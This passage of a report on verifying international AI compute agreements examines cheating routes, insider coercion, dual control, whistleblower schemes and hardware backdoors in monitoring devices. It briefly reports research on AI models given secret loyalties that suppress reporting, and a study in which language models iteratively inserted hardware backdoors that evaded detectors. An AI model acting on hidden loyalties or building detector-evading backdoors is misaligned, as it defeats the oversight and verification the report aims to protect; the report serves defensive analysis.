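- The prover scans the devices, takes a random sample apart and watches the manufacture.
- The devices have no internet connection, so they cannot easily send secrets out or receive a command to fail together.
- The prover's representatives accompany inspectors throughout their visits, as in nuclear arms control.

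The suggested arrangement for the analysis cluster has two layers. The verifier supplies and secures the machines, while the prover controls the space around them, checks everyone who leaves and blocks radio signals. Only a small amount of agreed information can come out.

Some of these precautions create new openings for the prover to cheat. A prover that scans a tap for spying equipment could also alter it, so the verifier needs to watch the scan or examine the tap afterwards. Cutting the devices off from the internet makes mass sabotage harder but also delays security updates. An evaluator who adds a safeguard for one side should therefore recheck the other side's inventory for changes.

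Similar worries led the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, to summon NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls by American legislators for location tracking in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained any backdoor that would allow remote access or control.

The regulator announced the summons without publishing technical evidence, so the accusation is weak grounds for believing that the chip had a backdoor. NVIDIA's denial may well be true, but a government that suspects the company of obeying Washington has no reason to accept its word. Even without a backdoor, the owner of a modern AI chip depends on the manufacturer, which normally decides what system software the chip will accept. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer that authority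 by revoking the manufacturer's key. In an agreement between rivals, both sides would then put the new holder at the top of their inventories.

The prover's risk is greatest when the same device both verifies and enforces. Ansari describes a proposal in which a chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. Whoever issues the licences could cripple a rival's AI industry by refusing to renew them, without any hidden backdoor. Some designs permanently disable a chip that detects tampering, so an outsider who set off the detector could destroy working hardware. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement however well it is engineered, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot switch off a member's reactors.

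One way to reduce this leverage is to require several governments to agree before anyone withholds a licence, although Ansari found no detailed design for this. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover could instead issue its own licences from a small number of known chips while the verifier monitors them. The verifier would see each licence but could not block it. The second option seems better for an agreement whose members mainly fear sabotage, because the verifier gets its information without gaining control over the prover's computers.

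### Undeclared chips as a rival route

A government that wants to train a forbidden model might use undeclared chips instead of those in the monitored data centre. If that is easier than cheating inside the data centre, securing the taps and keyholders will do little to stop it. Which route is easier depends on the cost of each, the chance of discovery and how much the government would lose if caught.

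Let *C* be the cost of a route, *q* the chance of discovery and *L* the loss from being caught. The expected cost of cheating is *C* + *qL*. With the subscript *u* for undeclared chips and *t* for tampering, the undeclared route is cheaper when

*C*ᵤ − *C*ₜ < (*q*ₜ − *q*ᵤ) × *L*.

Suppose the hidden run needs 10,000 chips. At $30,000 each, a 2023 price for NVIDIA's H100 that Baker and colleagues cite, they cost $300 million, before any spending on buildings or power. An OC4 tampering operation costs up to $10 million. If discovery would cost the government the equivalent of $10 billion in sanctions and lost trade, the $290 million difference is only 2.9 per cent of that loss. Undeclared chips are then the better choice if they reduce the chance of discovery by more than about three percentage points. For a state with a lot to lose, secrecy matters more than the price of the chips. The net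 cost of the chips is also lower than this calculation assumes, because the government can keep using them afterwards.

Undeclared chips are most attractive early in an agreement, when nobody has reliable records of the chips already sold. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If records missed just 1 per cent of them, 15,000 to 20,000 chips would be unaccounted for, enough for a large cluster. Smuggling on a useful scale is also plausible, since the $160 million worth of processors in the US prosecutions would be about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. A country that makes its own advanced chips could get undeclared ones even more easily, unless inspectors can monitor its factories.

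Such a cluster still needs a building, staff and a lot of electricity. Satellites may detect the construction or the heat. A government could build underground or underwater, but Baker and colleagues expect this to cost more and involve more accomplices, any of whom might talk. It could instead spread the work over many small sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to research that Ansari cites, though it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the largest models. Dividing the work makes satellite images less useful, but it does not help a government evade records that track each chip from the factory to its destruction.

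Tampering becomes the more attractive route as those records improve. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips as of 2023, so a verifier could realistically track new chips from the start. After several years, most of the world's useful chips would be in declared data centres. A cheat who needed thousands of closely connected chips would have to use some of those and defeat the equipment that monitors them. Tampering may also be easier from the first day if the prover's own country makes the taps, or if its intelligence service already controls a keyholder.

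A cheater can also combine the two by doing half the work on undeclared chips and half at a monitored site, so that neither part is large enough to break the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the size of the violation the agreement is meant to catch.

A cheat who uses undeclared chips also needs insiders. The records of each chip depend on factory clerks, customs officers and the companies that destroy old equipment. A disposal contractor who certifies that 5,000 chips were destroyed and then sells them has supplied a hidden cluster without touching any taps. These people need to be listed separately, even though none of them enters the data centre.

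## Assessing the risk of coerced insiders

The inventory shows which people could defeat the scheme, but not how likely they are to do it. Coercion is especially hard to estimate because an honest, competent and well-paid insider may become a risk only when someone threatens them.

### Coerced, bribed, ideological and unwitting insiders

Insiders who betray a scheme may act out of fear, for money or from conviction, or they may not realise what they are doing. Each case calls for different safeguards. Investigators can try to trace bribes, and better pay makes them less tempting. An ideological insider may have shown sympathy for the other side before taking the job, and a background check might reveal this. Training and review by a second person help most with an unwitting insider, such as an administrator who installs a malicious update in good faith.

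These measures do little against coercion. A coerced insider may have no suspicious income or opinions, and understands what is happening. But because the insider is unwilling, they may help the verifier if they have a safe way to do so.

Real cases often combine methods of recruitment. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) describes Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who gave secret documents to a businessman who paid for his trips to Las Vegas and his gambling there. Bergersen thought the information was going to Taiwan, but it went to China, so he was both bribed and deceived. A hidden FBI camera recorded him saying that he would go to jail if anyone found out. Herbig does not say that anyone threatened him, but a recruiter can threaten to expose an insider in that position, so bribery can easily become coercion.

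Vetting at hiring misses much of this. James Fondren, another of the same businessman's sources, was a retired Air Force officer who began writing paid papers for a Chinese contact in the late 1990s. He went back to work for the US government in 2001, regained his Top Secret clearance, and kept writing the papers until 2008. Vetting could have found that arrangement because it had already begun, but when coercion starts after hiring, the debt, affair or threat does not exist yet at the time of the check. Repeating the checks every few years helps with problems that build up slowly, but not with a threat made the day before a signature is needed.

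### Pressure from a government on its own citizens

A state can coerce its own citizens without blackmail, by giving them a legal order and punishing them if they refuse or talk about it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers issue secret notices requiring telecommunications companies to be able to assist with surveillance. Neither law concerns compute verification, but a government that wanted to cheat on an agreement could use similar powers or create new ones.

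A state can also put pressure on people through their families, even if those people live abroad. According to Herbig, communist governments could threaten people in the West during the Cold War through relatives trapped in Eastern Europe. Similarly, an inspector who lives safely in Geneva may have parents in the prover's capital.

If the prover's government decides to cheat, the evaluator should assume that it can control every post held by a citizen who lives in the country. It therefore makes little sense to estimate how likely a single technician there is to give in. The verifier's government has the same power over its own staff and could order an inspector to steal the prover's secrets or report a violation that never happened, so the prover has good reason to make the same assumption.

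### What the espionage records show

The best public figures on insiders' motives come from Herbig's study for the US Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). The study covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015. Researchers used published sources and recorded every motive they could identify, so one person can appear in several rows of the table. The columns group people by the year their espionage began.

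| Motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | 41 | 58 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 17 | 18 | 30 |
| Disgruntlement | 17 | 22 | 20 |
| Ingratiation (pleasing a relative, friend or handler) | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| Recognition | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Thrills | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Coercion | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Coercion played a part in 11 of the 209 cases, or about 5 per cent. In the 141 cases that began in 1980 or later, it was never the only or the main motive. Herbig attributes the decline to the fall of the Iron Curtain, which removed the threat to relatives in Eastern Europe, and to Americans' growing acceptance of homosexuality, which meant fewer people feared exposure. *Treason 101*, an older American summary of espionage cases, also describes recruitment by coercion as rare, but it appears to rest on an earlier version of similar data,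 so it adds little independent support.

These figures are easy to misuse because they show what share of known spies were coerced, while the evaluator wants to know what share of trusted staff could be coerced. To estimate that, the researchers would also have to count people who were threatened but refused, and people who were never approached.

They probably also undercount coercion. Threats may not appear in published sources, especially if the victim is still afraid, and Herbig acknowledges that judging the relative importance of motives is subjective. Some cases also come to light very late, so more from the latest period may still emerge. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer who gave classified documents to Israel, stopped in 1985, and the FBI arrested him in 2008.

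A rough calculation shows how much undercounting could matter. If coerced spies are half as likely as other spies to enter the records, the 11 known cases would represent 22 actual cases, and the true share would be 22 out of 220, or 10 per cent. If they are a fifth as likely, the share would be 55 out of 253, or about 22 per cent. Nobody knows the right correction, so these figures are only illustrative.

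Even a complete count of American spies would be a poor guide to the risk of coercion in a verification scheme. An intelligence service that wants military secrets can usually choose among thousands of people who have them, or wait for a volunteer. Sixty per cent of the spies who began after 1990 had volunteered. Someone who needs a signature from one of two keyholders has neither option, and may turn to threats if neither keyholder wants money. The data also leave out insiders who act on their own government's orders, because a government does not prosecute its citizens for obeying it. In an agreement between rivals, those insiders are the most important case.

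### The 2026 allegations at NVIDIA

A recent case shows how little an outsider may be able to establish while events are unfolding. On 29 October 2026, the New York Times reported that US officials knew of a connection between Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, an NVIDIA customer in Singapore. The two are not related. According to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026), the Times said officials had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing.

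Other accounts are more cautious. Khaleej Times' *Could Huang, Nvidia and company's board be held liable over affair scandal?* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that US intelligence agencies were trying to determine her ties to China's Ministry of State Security. Reuters could not independently verify the allegation, and China's foreign ministry called it groundless. According to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia* (in Ukrainian), the US attorney general said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not established whether she was a spy.

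NVIDIA's board opened an independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets or US national security, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia probes whether CEO Huang was target of foreign intelligence effort* (2026). Huang resigned in mid-November after a further report about his private life, although Stanciuc's later article on Fleet Intelligence still called him chief executive. As of 20 November, nobody had accused him of a crime.

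None of these reports alleges that anyone blackmailed him or tampered with NVIDIA's chips or signing keys. The Israeli news site ynet also mentions an older, unrelated Bloomberg story, which claimed that China had arranged for spying components to be installed in Supermicro servers.

The case is therefore not evidence of how often coercion succeeds, but it is a reason to include suppliers' executives in the inventory. The evaluator should ask what each executive could bring about without anyone else's agreement. For example, an executive who can't sign software may be able to replace the employee who does.

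### The Northern Bank robbery

The usual defence against a corrupt insider is *dual control*, which requires two people to act before anything important can happen. A robbery in Belfast in December 2004 showed how coercion can defeat it. The Northern Bank kept large sums in an underground cash centre, and two officials held the keys.

On the evening of Sunday 19 December, armed men went to both officials' homes and took their families hostage. The gang threatened to kill the hostages if the officials did not cooperate. The officials went to work as usual on Monday and, after their colleagues had left, let the gang take about £26.5 million. Police blamed the Provisional IRA, which denied involvement.

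Vetting could hardly have prevented this, because the gang did not need to find anything shameful in either man's past. Following the rules more carefully would not have helped either, because dual control requires only that both officials be present and cooperate, and they did. The bank assumed that corrupting two people would be much harder than corrupting one, but the gang reached both in the same night.

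Police later charged one of the officials with taking part in the robbery, but he was acquitted in 2008. An insider who reads about that case might reasonably fear that reporting a threat will make him a suspect. An evaluator should ask how a scheme would treat someone in the same position.

### The arithmetic of dual control

Let *p* be the probability that an attacker can corrupt one particular keyholder during the life of the agreement. If the two keyholders are independent, the probability that both fail is *p*². Let *c* be the probability of a single event that reaches both of them, such as a gang that threatens both families or a government order to their shared employer. Then

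P(both fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*².

With *p* = 0.05 and no shared event, the scheme's chance of failure is 0.25 per cent. With *c* = 0.02, it is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025, or about 2.2 per cent. A 2 per cent chance of a shared event therefore makes the scheme about nine times as likely to fail. The inputs to this section's calculations are illustrative and do not come from any real scheme.

Separating the original two keyholders reduces the risk more than adding a third. If three keyholders were fully independent, the chance that all of them fail would be about 0.01 per cent, but with the same 2 per cent chance (*c*) of an event that reaches all three, it is about 2.0 per cent. If the original two live in different countries, work for different employers and don't appear together on a public staff list, *c* might fall to 0.5 per cent, and the chance that both fail would be about 0.75 per cent.

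The danger is greater where one person has sole control. Suppose that a national scheme covers many data centres and has 50 posts whose holders could each defeat a safeguard alone. If each holder has a 1 per cent chance of giving in, the probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5 per cent.

Putting two independent people in each post would cut this to about 0.5 per cent. But if each pair also has a 0.2 per cent chance of a single event compromising both people, the figure rises to about 10 per cent. Dual control is still a large improvement on sole control. The evaluator should ask what the two people in each pair have in common before accepting the 0.5 per cent figure.

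No one can measure *p* for a particular person, so it is better to repeat the calculation with a range of values, perhaps 1 to 10 per cent, and see whether the ranking of the posts changes. Investigating the keyholders' private lives for a better estimate would be a mistake, because a file of their debts, affairs and sick relatives would be very useful to a blackmailer, and whoever kept it would also have to be listed near the top of the inventory. The evaluator can learn more by examining the post itself, including how quickly anyone would notice a dishonest act and whether the holder could report a threat without the attacker finding out.

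### Making the right person harder to reach

Dual control can fail if the second keyholder always signs whatever the first has signed, because an attacker then needs to coerce only the first. The second keyholder therefore needs enough time and skill to check the software independently. Evaluators should also check whether one person might end up with both keys during holidays.

Random assignment makes it harder for an attacker to know which inspectors to threaten. Suppose the invented data centre chooses two of its 12 inspectors by lot for each visit, and an attacker already controls two of the 12. There are 66 possible pairs, so the chance that both inspectors on a visit are corrupt is 1 in 66, about 1.5 per cent. Over 50 visits, however, the chance that the corrupt pair is chosen at least once rises to about 53 per cent, so an attacker who needs only one unchecked visit can wait for it.

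The draw should take place as late as possible, because a longer gap before the visit gives someone more time to approach the chosen inspectors. Both sides should contribute to the random choice, so that neither can steer it. Travel arrangements can defeat both precautions. If only two inspectors have valid visas that week, the prover knows who is coming before the draw.

Rotation, which moves people to new posts at regular intervals, limits how long a coerced person is useful to an attacker but increases the number of people the attacker can target. Over ten years, two keyholder posts that change hands every year give the attacker 20 people to try instead of two. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of giving in while holding a key, the chance that at least one does rises from 2 to about 18 per cent. Rotation therefore suits the analyst who reviews alarms, who would have to dismiss them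 dishonestly for months to hide a long training run. It is less suitable for a keyholder who could do the damage with one signature, unless the devices actually require two signatures.

Teams of mixed nationality make it harder for one government to give a lawful order to every member. A team with one member from each rival state also gives each side a witness. Baker and colleagues suggest a variation in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. But nationality is only one source of leverage. Two inspectors with different passports may live in the same city, depend on the same employer or have relatives in the prover's country.

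Excluding everyone with relatives abroad would be a crude solution. In Herbig's latest group, 31 of the 67 offenders had foreign relatives, but the researchers identified coercion in only two cases. Exclusion would also rule out many of the people with the languages and experience that a mixed team needs. A more sensible rule would keep people with relatives abroad out of posts where they would have sole control.

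### Helping people who come under threat

A *duress signal* is a discreet sign that someone is acting under threat, such as a second passcode that appears to work normally but alerts a security team. It can work because a coerced insider usually wants the attack to fail. But the attacker probably knows that such signals exist and may have told the victim what will happen if anyone raises the alarm. A keyholder whose child is a hostage will use the signal only if the response is invisible to the attacker and the responders are competent.

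If every software release waits three days before taking effect, a security team can use that time to investigate a keyholder's call for help without alerting the attacker. If releases normally take effect at once, any delay may reveal that the keyholder has asked for help. Each signal should go to both the prover's and the verifier's representatives, because the recipients could also be targeted. But if the prover's own government is making the threat, notifying both sides would reveal the call for help to that government, so keyholders also need a way to alert the verifier alone.

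Many people will not report pressure even when they have little to fear. *Economic Espionage*, by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes an experiment in which employees received three mock recruitment messages, each more direct than the last. The researchers based them on real messages from foreign adversaries. No more than 39 per cent of incidents led to a report.

If each of the two keyholders independently had a 39 per cent chance of reporting an approach, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.61², or about 63 per cent. That is probably too optimistic for coercion, because the messages in the experiment offered contact and did not threaten anyone's family. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the combined chance falls to 19 per cent. A safeguard that relies on staff to report threats should therefore count as partial, unless the scheme has its own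 evidence that staff do report them.

An amnesty could lead more insiders to report pressure. It would promise that anyone who reports promptly will keep their job and will not be punished for the secret being used against them, within agreed limits. Without that promise, a keyholder with a hidden debt may expect to be dismissed for reporting, so the blackmailer can exploit the fear of losing the job as well as the fear of exposure. The amnesty won't work if the organisation can't keep its promise. A company cannot grant immunity from criminal law, and an employee is unlikely to trust an amnesty from the government that is applying the pressure.

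An amnesty for coerced insiders needs limits. If it covered any dishonest act, however late the confession, a willing accomplice could claim coercion once an investigation started. One possible rule is to protect people who report before the dishonest software takes effect and to consider later reports case by case. The three-day waiting period for releases would then also give the keyholder time to reconsider.

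Families need protection as well, since threats against them may work on people who would resist threats to themselves. Support could include secure housing, an emergency contact who is always available and, in serious cases, relocation abroad. This support is expensive and hard to provide to relatives under the hostile government's control. An adversary could also use the list of protected families to find targets, so the scheme has to guard it as carefully as the keys.

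### How far large conspiracies leak

One reassuring argument is that a big secret operation needs many people, and some of them will talk. Baker and colleagues support it with the number of contributors AI developers have listed for their models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These counts are not consistent with each other and probably leave out people such as data-centre maintenance staff.

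If *n* people know about a violation and each independently discloses it with probability *q*, the chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The formula is the same as for the 50 posts with sole control, but here a larger number of people helps the verifier.

| People who know | Chance of a disclosure if *q* = 1% | Chance of a disclosure if *q* = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
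| 287 | 94% | 25% |
| 1,254 | More than 99.9% | 71% |

A lot depends on *q*, which a prover can reduce. Baker and colleagues concede that a violator could restrict the secret to a small group of well-vetted people and keep them under surveillance. Surveillance also makes the members less independent of one another, because one arrest may silence the rest.

Many of the people who work on a model can also be unaware that anything is wrong. An engineer on a secret training run may assume that managers declared it to the verifier. The large workforce behind the hidden run protects the verifier only if its members can find out what the prover declared. Coercion is also easy to keep secret, since only the victim and the people making the threat have to know about it.

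The argument is stronger for hardware. Many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a changed chip design, at least where no government controls the company. Few specialists could design such an attack, either. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed put the number of hardware security researchers in the United States at 100 to 200, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200 serious ones. The verifier might be able to identify most of the leading researchers and give each a chance to report. A state that trained its own specialists in secret would escape this check.

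### Whistleblower programmes as a defence and a target

Whistleblower programmes are meant to raise *q* by making disclosure safer and more rewarding. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit a building secured by the verifier, because the prover may be watching their phones and computers. If all visits last the same length of time, the prover can't tell who reported something. Only employees in relevant posts would go, since companies such as the chipmaker TSMC have around 100,000 employees.

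During the visit, employees could read the parts of the prover's declarations that concern their own work. The engineer on the secret run could then see that the declarations omit it. Baker and colleagues suggest using an isolated computer, with representatives of both sides in the room but unable to see the screen, so that the verifier does not learn the prover's secrets and the prover does not learn what the employee has read. This seems to be one of the most useful proposals in the personnel layers because it lets employees discover a violation that nobody told them about.

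Financial rewards can also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, and it awarded about $600 million in 2023. Rewards may also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for reports that someone else can confirm. They also suggest offering asylum, which could matter more than money to someone who has informed on their own government.

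An attacker has good reason to target such a programme, because whoever runs it learns which employees are willing to talk. After one betrayal, other employees would probably stop using it. The prover could also send impostors or people with nothing to tell. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing visitors with public records and checking whether they know what their job requires. They also point out that any impostor could reveal the deception.

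The verifier can abuse the programme too, by pressing employees for trade secrets during their private visits. To guard against this, both sides could agree on the questions in advance, so that an employee who is asked a different one can tell the prover. But this encourages employees to discuss with their employer a conversation that should be confidential. It would be safer for them to send complaints to a representative from a third country.

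An evaluator can test parts of the reporting system without threatening anyone, for example by having volunteers submit harmless trial reports and checking whether they reach two separate offices unaltered. A period without real reports is much harder to interpret, because there may have been no violation or staff may not trust the programme enough to report one.

All these defences rely on a large workforce, and AI may shrink it. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain to manage, oversee AI systems, and build and maintain data centres. They also suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A prover could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it could then become whistleblowers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn in *AI Integrity* that attackers could give AI models secret loyalties, although they think current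 models are not yet capable of the most sophisticated kind. A model with such a loyalty might fail to report the violation it was supposed to report.

A smaller workforce gives an attacker fewer people to threaten, but each of them may control more. If one administrator and a set of AI agents replace a team of 50, the attacker only has to coerce the administrator, and there are 49 fewer colleagues who might notice.

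## Assessing whether the hardware contains a backdoor

Honest staff cannot make a verification scheme secure if someone altered its devices before delivery. After assessing the staff, the evaluator therefore has to examine the taps, the chips and the analysis cluster, and ask who had a chance to alter them and whether any practical test would reveal the change.

### What a backdoor could do and when someone could add it

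A backdoor can corrupt the evidence in several ways. It can produce a *false reading*, such as a fingerprint that matches the declared job while the chips run a different one. It can leak a key, so the attacker can sign false statements in the device's name from another computer. Or it can leave a *silent gap*, in which a tap skips some traffic without reporting that anything is missing.

A false reading may conflict with a power meter or with the results of re-running the work. A silent gap in the readings may also conflict with the power meter if the hidden job is big enough to affect the site's energy use. A leaked key is harder to notice because the device keeps working properly and its own readings are true, while the forged readings come from elsewhere and carry a valid signature.

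| Stage | Who could make the change | Possible effect on the scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | The designer, an employee or a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks | Every tap skips certain traffic (silent gap) |
| Design tools | The supplier of the software that turns a design into a layout | Signing keys look random but the attacker can guess them (leaked key) |
| Manufacture | The chip factory, or anyone who can edit the files it receives | A security check always passes (false reading) |
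| Packaging | The firm that seals the chip in its case | A substitute chip or extra part passes on secrets (leaked key) |
| Board assembly | The plant that mounts chips on circuit boards | An added part changes data before the tap reads it (false reading) |
| Firmware | Whoever writes, signs or installs the device's built-in software | Any of the three, plus a false report of which software is running |

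A backdoor added through the design or the tools reaches every device. All 10,000 taps in the hypothetical data centre would then behave alike, so comparing them with one another would not reveal it. Someone at the packaging or assembly stage could alter only the devices bound for one customer, and comparing those with taps sold elsewhere might reveal the backdoor.

Most companies that design chips don't own a factory, so they send layout files to an outside one. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person with access to those files could swap a few parts of the circuit, and the normal production process would then build the change into the chips. Baker and colleagues' interviewee may be right that many people inside a design company would know about a changed chip, but that doesn't protect against changes made after the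 files leave the company. The inventory should therefore have a separate entry for the handover to the factory, with a lower effort rating than the entry for the tap manufacturer.

### How small a change can be

An evaluator who looks only for extra components can miss a backdoor. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues changed what a circuit does by altering only its doping, the traces of other elements that give each part of the silicon its electrical properties. They added no transistors and moved no wires. One of their examples weakened a random-number generator based on an Intel design. To guess its output, an attacker would have to try about 2³² possibilities instead of 2¹²⁸, which would take about four seconds at a billion guesses per second. The generator's output still passed standard tests of randomness.

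For *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues had a working processor manufactured with a backdoor. The backdoor, which could be as small as a single logic gate, let an ordinary program take full control of the processor. An unusual pattern of activity over time triggered it, and ordinary test programs did not produce that pattern.

Neither experiment is evidence that anyone has put such a backdoor into a commercial product, but their results make it unsafe to argue that a device must be clean because nobody has seen anything odd. Special forms of electron microscopy can in principle reveal the doping attack by showing differences in doping, though Dorschel and colleagues expect this to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip.

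### What each examination compares

Every method of examination compares the device with something else, so it can only be as good as the thing it uses for comparison.

| Method | What it compares | What it needs | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional tests | Outputs with correct answers | A working device and a specification | Backdoors whose trigger does not occur during the test |
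| Side-channel comparison | Power use, timing or radio emissions with those of a reference chip | A reference chip known to be clean | Effects smaller than normal differences between chips, and any backdoor in the reference chip |
| X-ray imaging | Internal structure with the layout | A particle accelerator, for the finest detail | Small features, on ordinary equipment |
| Delayering and electron microscopy | Images of the chip's layers with the layout | The layout files, a laboratory and a chip to destroy | Parts that look alike, most changes to doping, and every chip outside the sample |
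| Circuit extraction | The circuit reconstructed from images with the intended one | Clear images of all the wiring and a lot of expert work | Anything the images miss, and any harmful function in the intended circuit |
| Formal verification | The design with written rules about its behaviour | The source design and a complete set of rules | Behaviour that no rule covers, and later changes |

Functional tests are cheap and worth running on every device, although a long trigger makes them almost useless against a careful attacker.

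Side-channel comparison can in principle detect a backdoor before it is triggered, because extra circuitry uses a little power even when idle. But clean chips also differ slightly from one another. Suppose power use varies by about 1 per cent from chip to chip (one standard deviation) and a backdoor adds 0.01 per cent. Repeated measurements of one chip will remove the instrument's noise, but not the differences between chips. Averaging over many chips would help, but an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would require about 157,000 clean chips and as many suspect ones, by the standard sample-size formula. The invented data centre has only 10,000 taps. Measuring small regions of each chip separately improves the odds, because the backdoor then accounts for a larger share of each reading.

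The side-channel test also needs a reference chip that is known to be clean. An evaluator who relies only on the manufacturer's assurance may be comparing one backdoored chip with another. Evaluators usually address this by measuring some chips, then taking them apart and inspecting them under a microscope. If those chips are clean, their measurements serve as the reference for the rest, so the side-channel test depends on the microscope inspection.

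X-ray imaging leaves a chip usable, so a verifier could in theory scan every device before installing it. But detailed X-ray imaging requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, and infrared imaging cannot yet show enough detail to replace it. The realistic way to inspect the individual logic circuits on a modern chip is still to take a sample of chips, grind or etch them down, and photograph them with an electron microscope.

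### A blind trial on real chips

In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues published a rare blind test of this kind of microscopy, described in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. Thorben Moos had designed several chips and had them manufactured in four process generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres after the approximate size of their smallest features. He could not alter the finished chips, so he changed 40 details in the design files. His colleagues then had to find the mismatches between the chips and the files without knowing where they were or what they looked like.

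They found 37 of the 40. They also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million *standard cells*, the small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple logical operation. That is a low rate per cell, but only about 7 per cent of the cells they flagged had a real mismatch. On a chip with a single altered cell, an analyst might check hundreds of harmless ones before finding it, and on a clean chip every flag would be false.

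All three misses were at 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the same images with a new method and reported separate results for the 24 changes in which Moos had replaced one cell with another.

| Process generation | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found by the new method | False alarms with the new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
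| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

Despite the overall score of 37 out of 40, half the replaced cells on the newest of the four chips went undetected. The new method found all 24, but its designers used a published data set whose results they already knew, so this was not a second blind trial. The samples are also small, and a method that misses 39 per cent of changes would still find six out of six about 5 per cent of the time.

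Ruhr University Bochum reports that a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells at 28 nanometres, and the team hoped that a clean room and better microscopes would help. Inspecting even a modest chip takes a lot of work. The picture of the 65-nanometre chip combines 4,225 microscope images and covers about 571,000 cells.

AI chips are much larger and are made with newer processes that have smaller features. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors. If a chip of that size had a billion standard cells (an invented round number) and the 2023 rate of false alarms still held, there would be about 330,000 false alarms to check. At a minute each, that would take one person roughly three years. A state could pay for this work on a few chips, but nobody has published such a trial on a leading AI chip, so the real rate could be much higher. Where older processes are fast enough, it would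 make sense to use them for taps and other verification devices, because their cells are easier to check.

### Different cells that look the same

The trial's attacker was also unsophisticated, because Moos's replacements were essentially random. A real attacker would choose substitutes that are hard to see, so Dorschel and colleagues asked how many pairs of cells in each chip's library would allow such a swap.

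The researchers compared cells by their *vias*, the tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots under the microscope. If two cells have 16 distinct via positions between them and 12 coincide, their similarity is 12/16, or 0.75, while identical patterns score 1. To reduce the effect of blurred or dirty images, they built a typical pattern for each type of cell from up to 50 examples. They then compared all the types that have the same width but different functions.

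At 28 nanometres, five pairs of cells had identical patterns, compared with one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometres and none at 65. Average similarity was also higher at 28 nanometres, at 0.5 versus 0.35 to 0.37 in the older generations. In nearly all the closest pairs, one cell does the logical opposite of the other, so swapping them can turn a "no" into a "yes" without changing any wiring.

Better microscopes of the same kind would not solve this, because the via patterns are identical. Substitutions can also go undetected when no pairs are identical. At 65 nanometres, the new method missed about half of the substitutions for two of the ten most similar pairs.

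To show that such swaps matter, the researchers designed, but did not manufacture, two versions of a small open-source processor in which the check on access to protected memory always grants access. The 28-nanometre version needed two substituted cells and the 65-nanometre version needed three. This backdoor has no trigger, so a functional test that tried to break the memory rule would expose it at once. A hidden trigger would take many more substitutions, leaving more changes to find under a microscope.

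An honest designer can remedy this by having the design software avoid the nine types of cell in the five identical pairs. Doing so made the 28-nanometre design 0.013 per cent larger and increased its power use by 0.022 per cent. An attacker at the factory could still insert the banned cells, but they would no longer resemble anything in the design. If the taps do not exist yet, the evaluator should ask for this restriction before paying for more microscopy.

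Dorschel and colleagues would begin even earlier, with controls on who can change the design files and a record of every change. They would then run electrical tests routinely and use microscopy where the stakes justify it. They expect look-alike cells to become more common in newer generations, but this is still a hypothesis because they had only one library at 28 nanometres and nothing newer.

### Learned detectors and attackers that adapt

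Other researchers train AI systems to recognise backdoors, mostly in the source code of a chip's design, before manufacture. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes one detector whose F1 score, which penalises both missed backdoors and false alarms, was 99 per cent. Such scores can be misleading if the test backdoors resemble those in the training data.

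In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested backdoor detection against attackers that adapt. They had four language models insert backdoors into four small designs, with up to four attempts per task, and told the models whenever a detector caught the backdoor. Across 64 tasks, the share in which the backdoor evaded the detector rose from 12.5 per cent on the first attempt to 36 per cent by the fourth. Claude Opus 4.5, the most successful model, reached 68.75 per cent.

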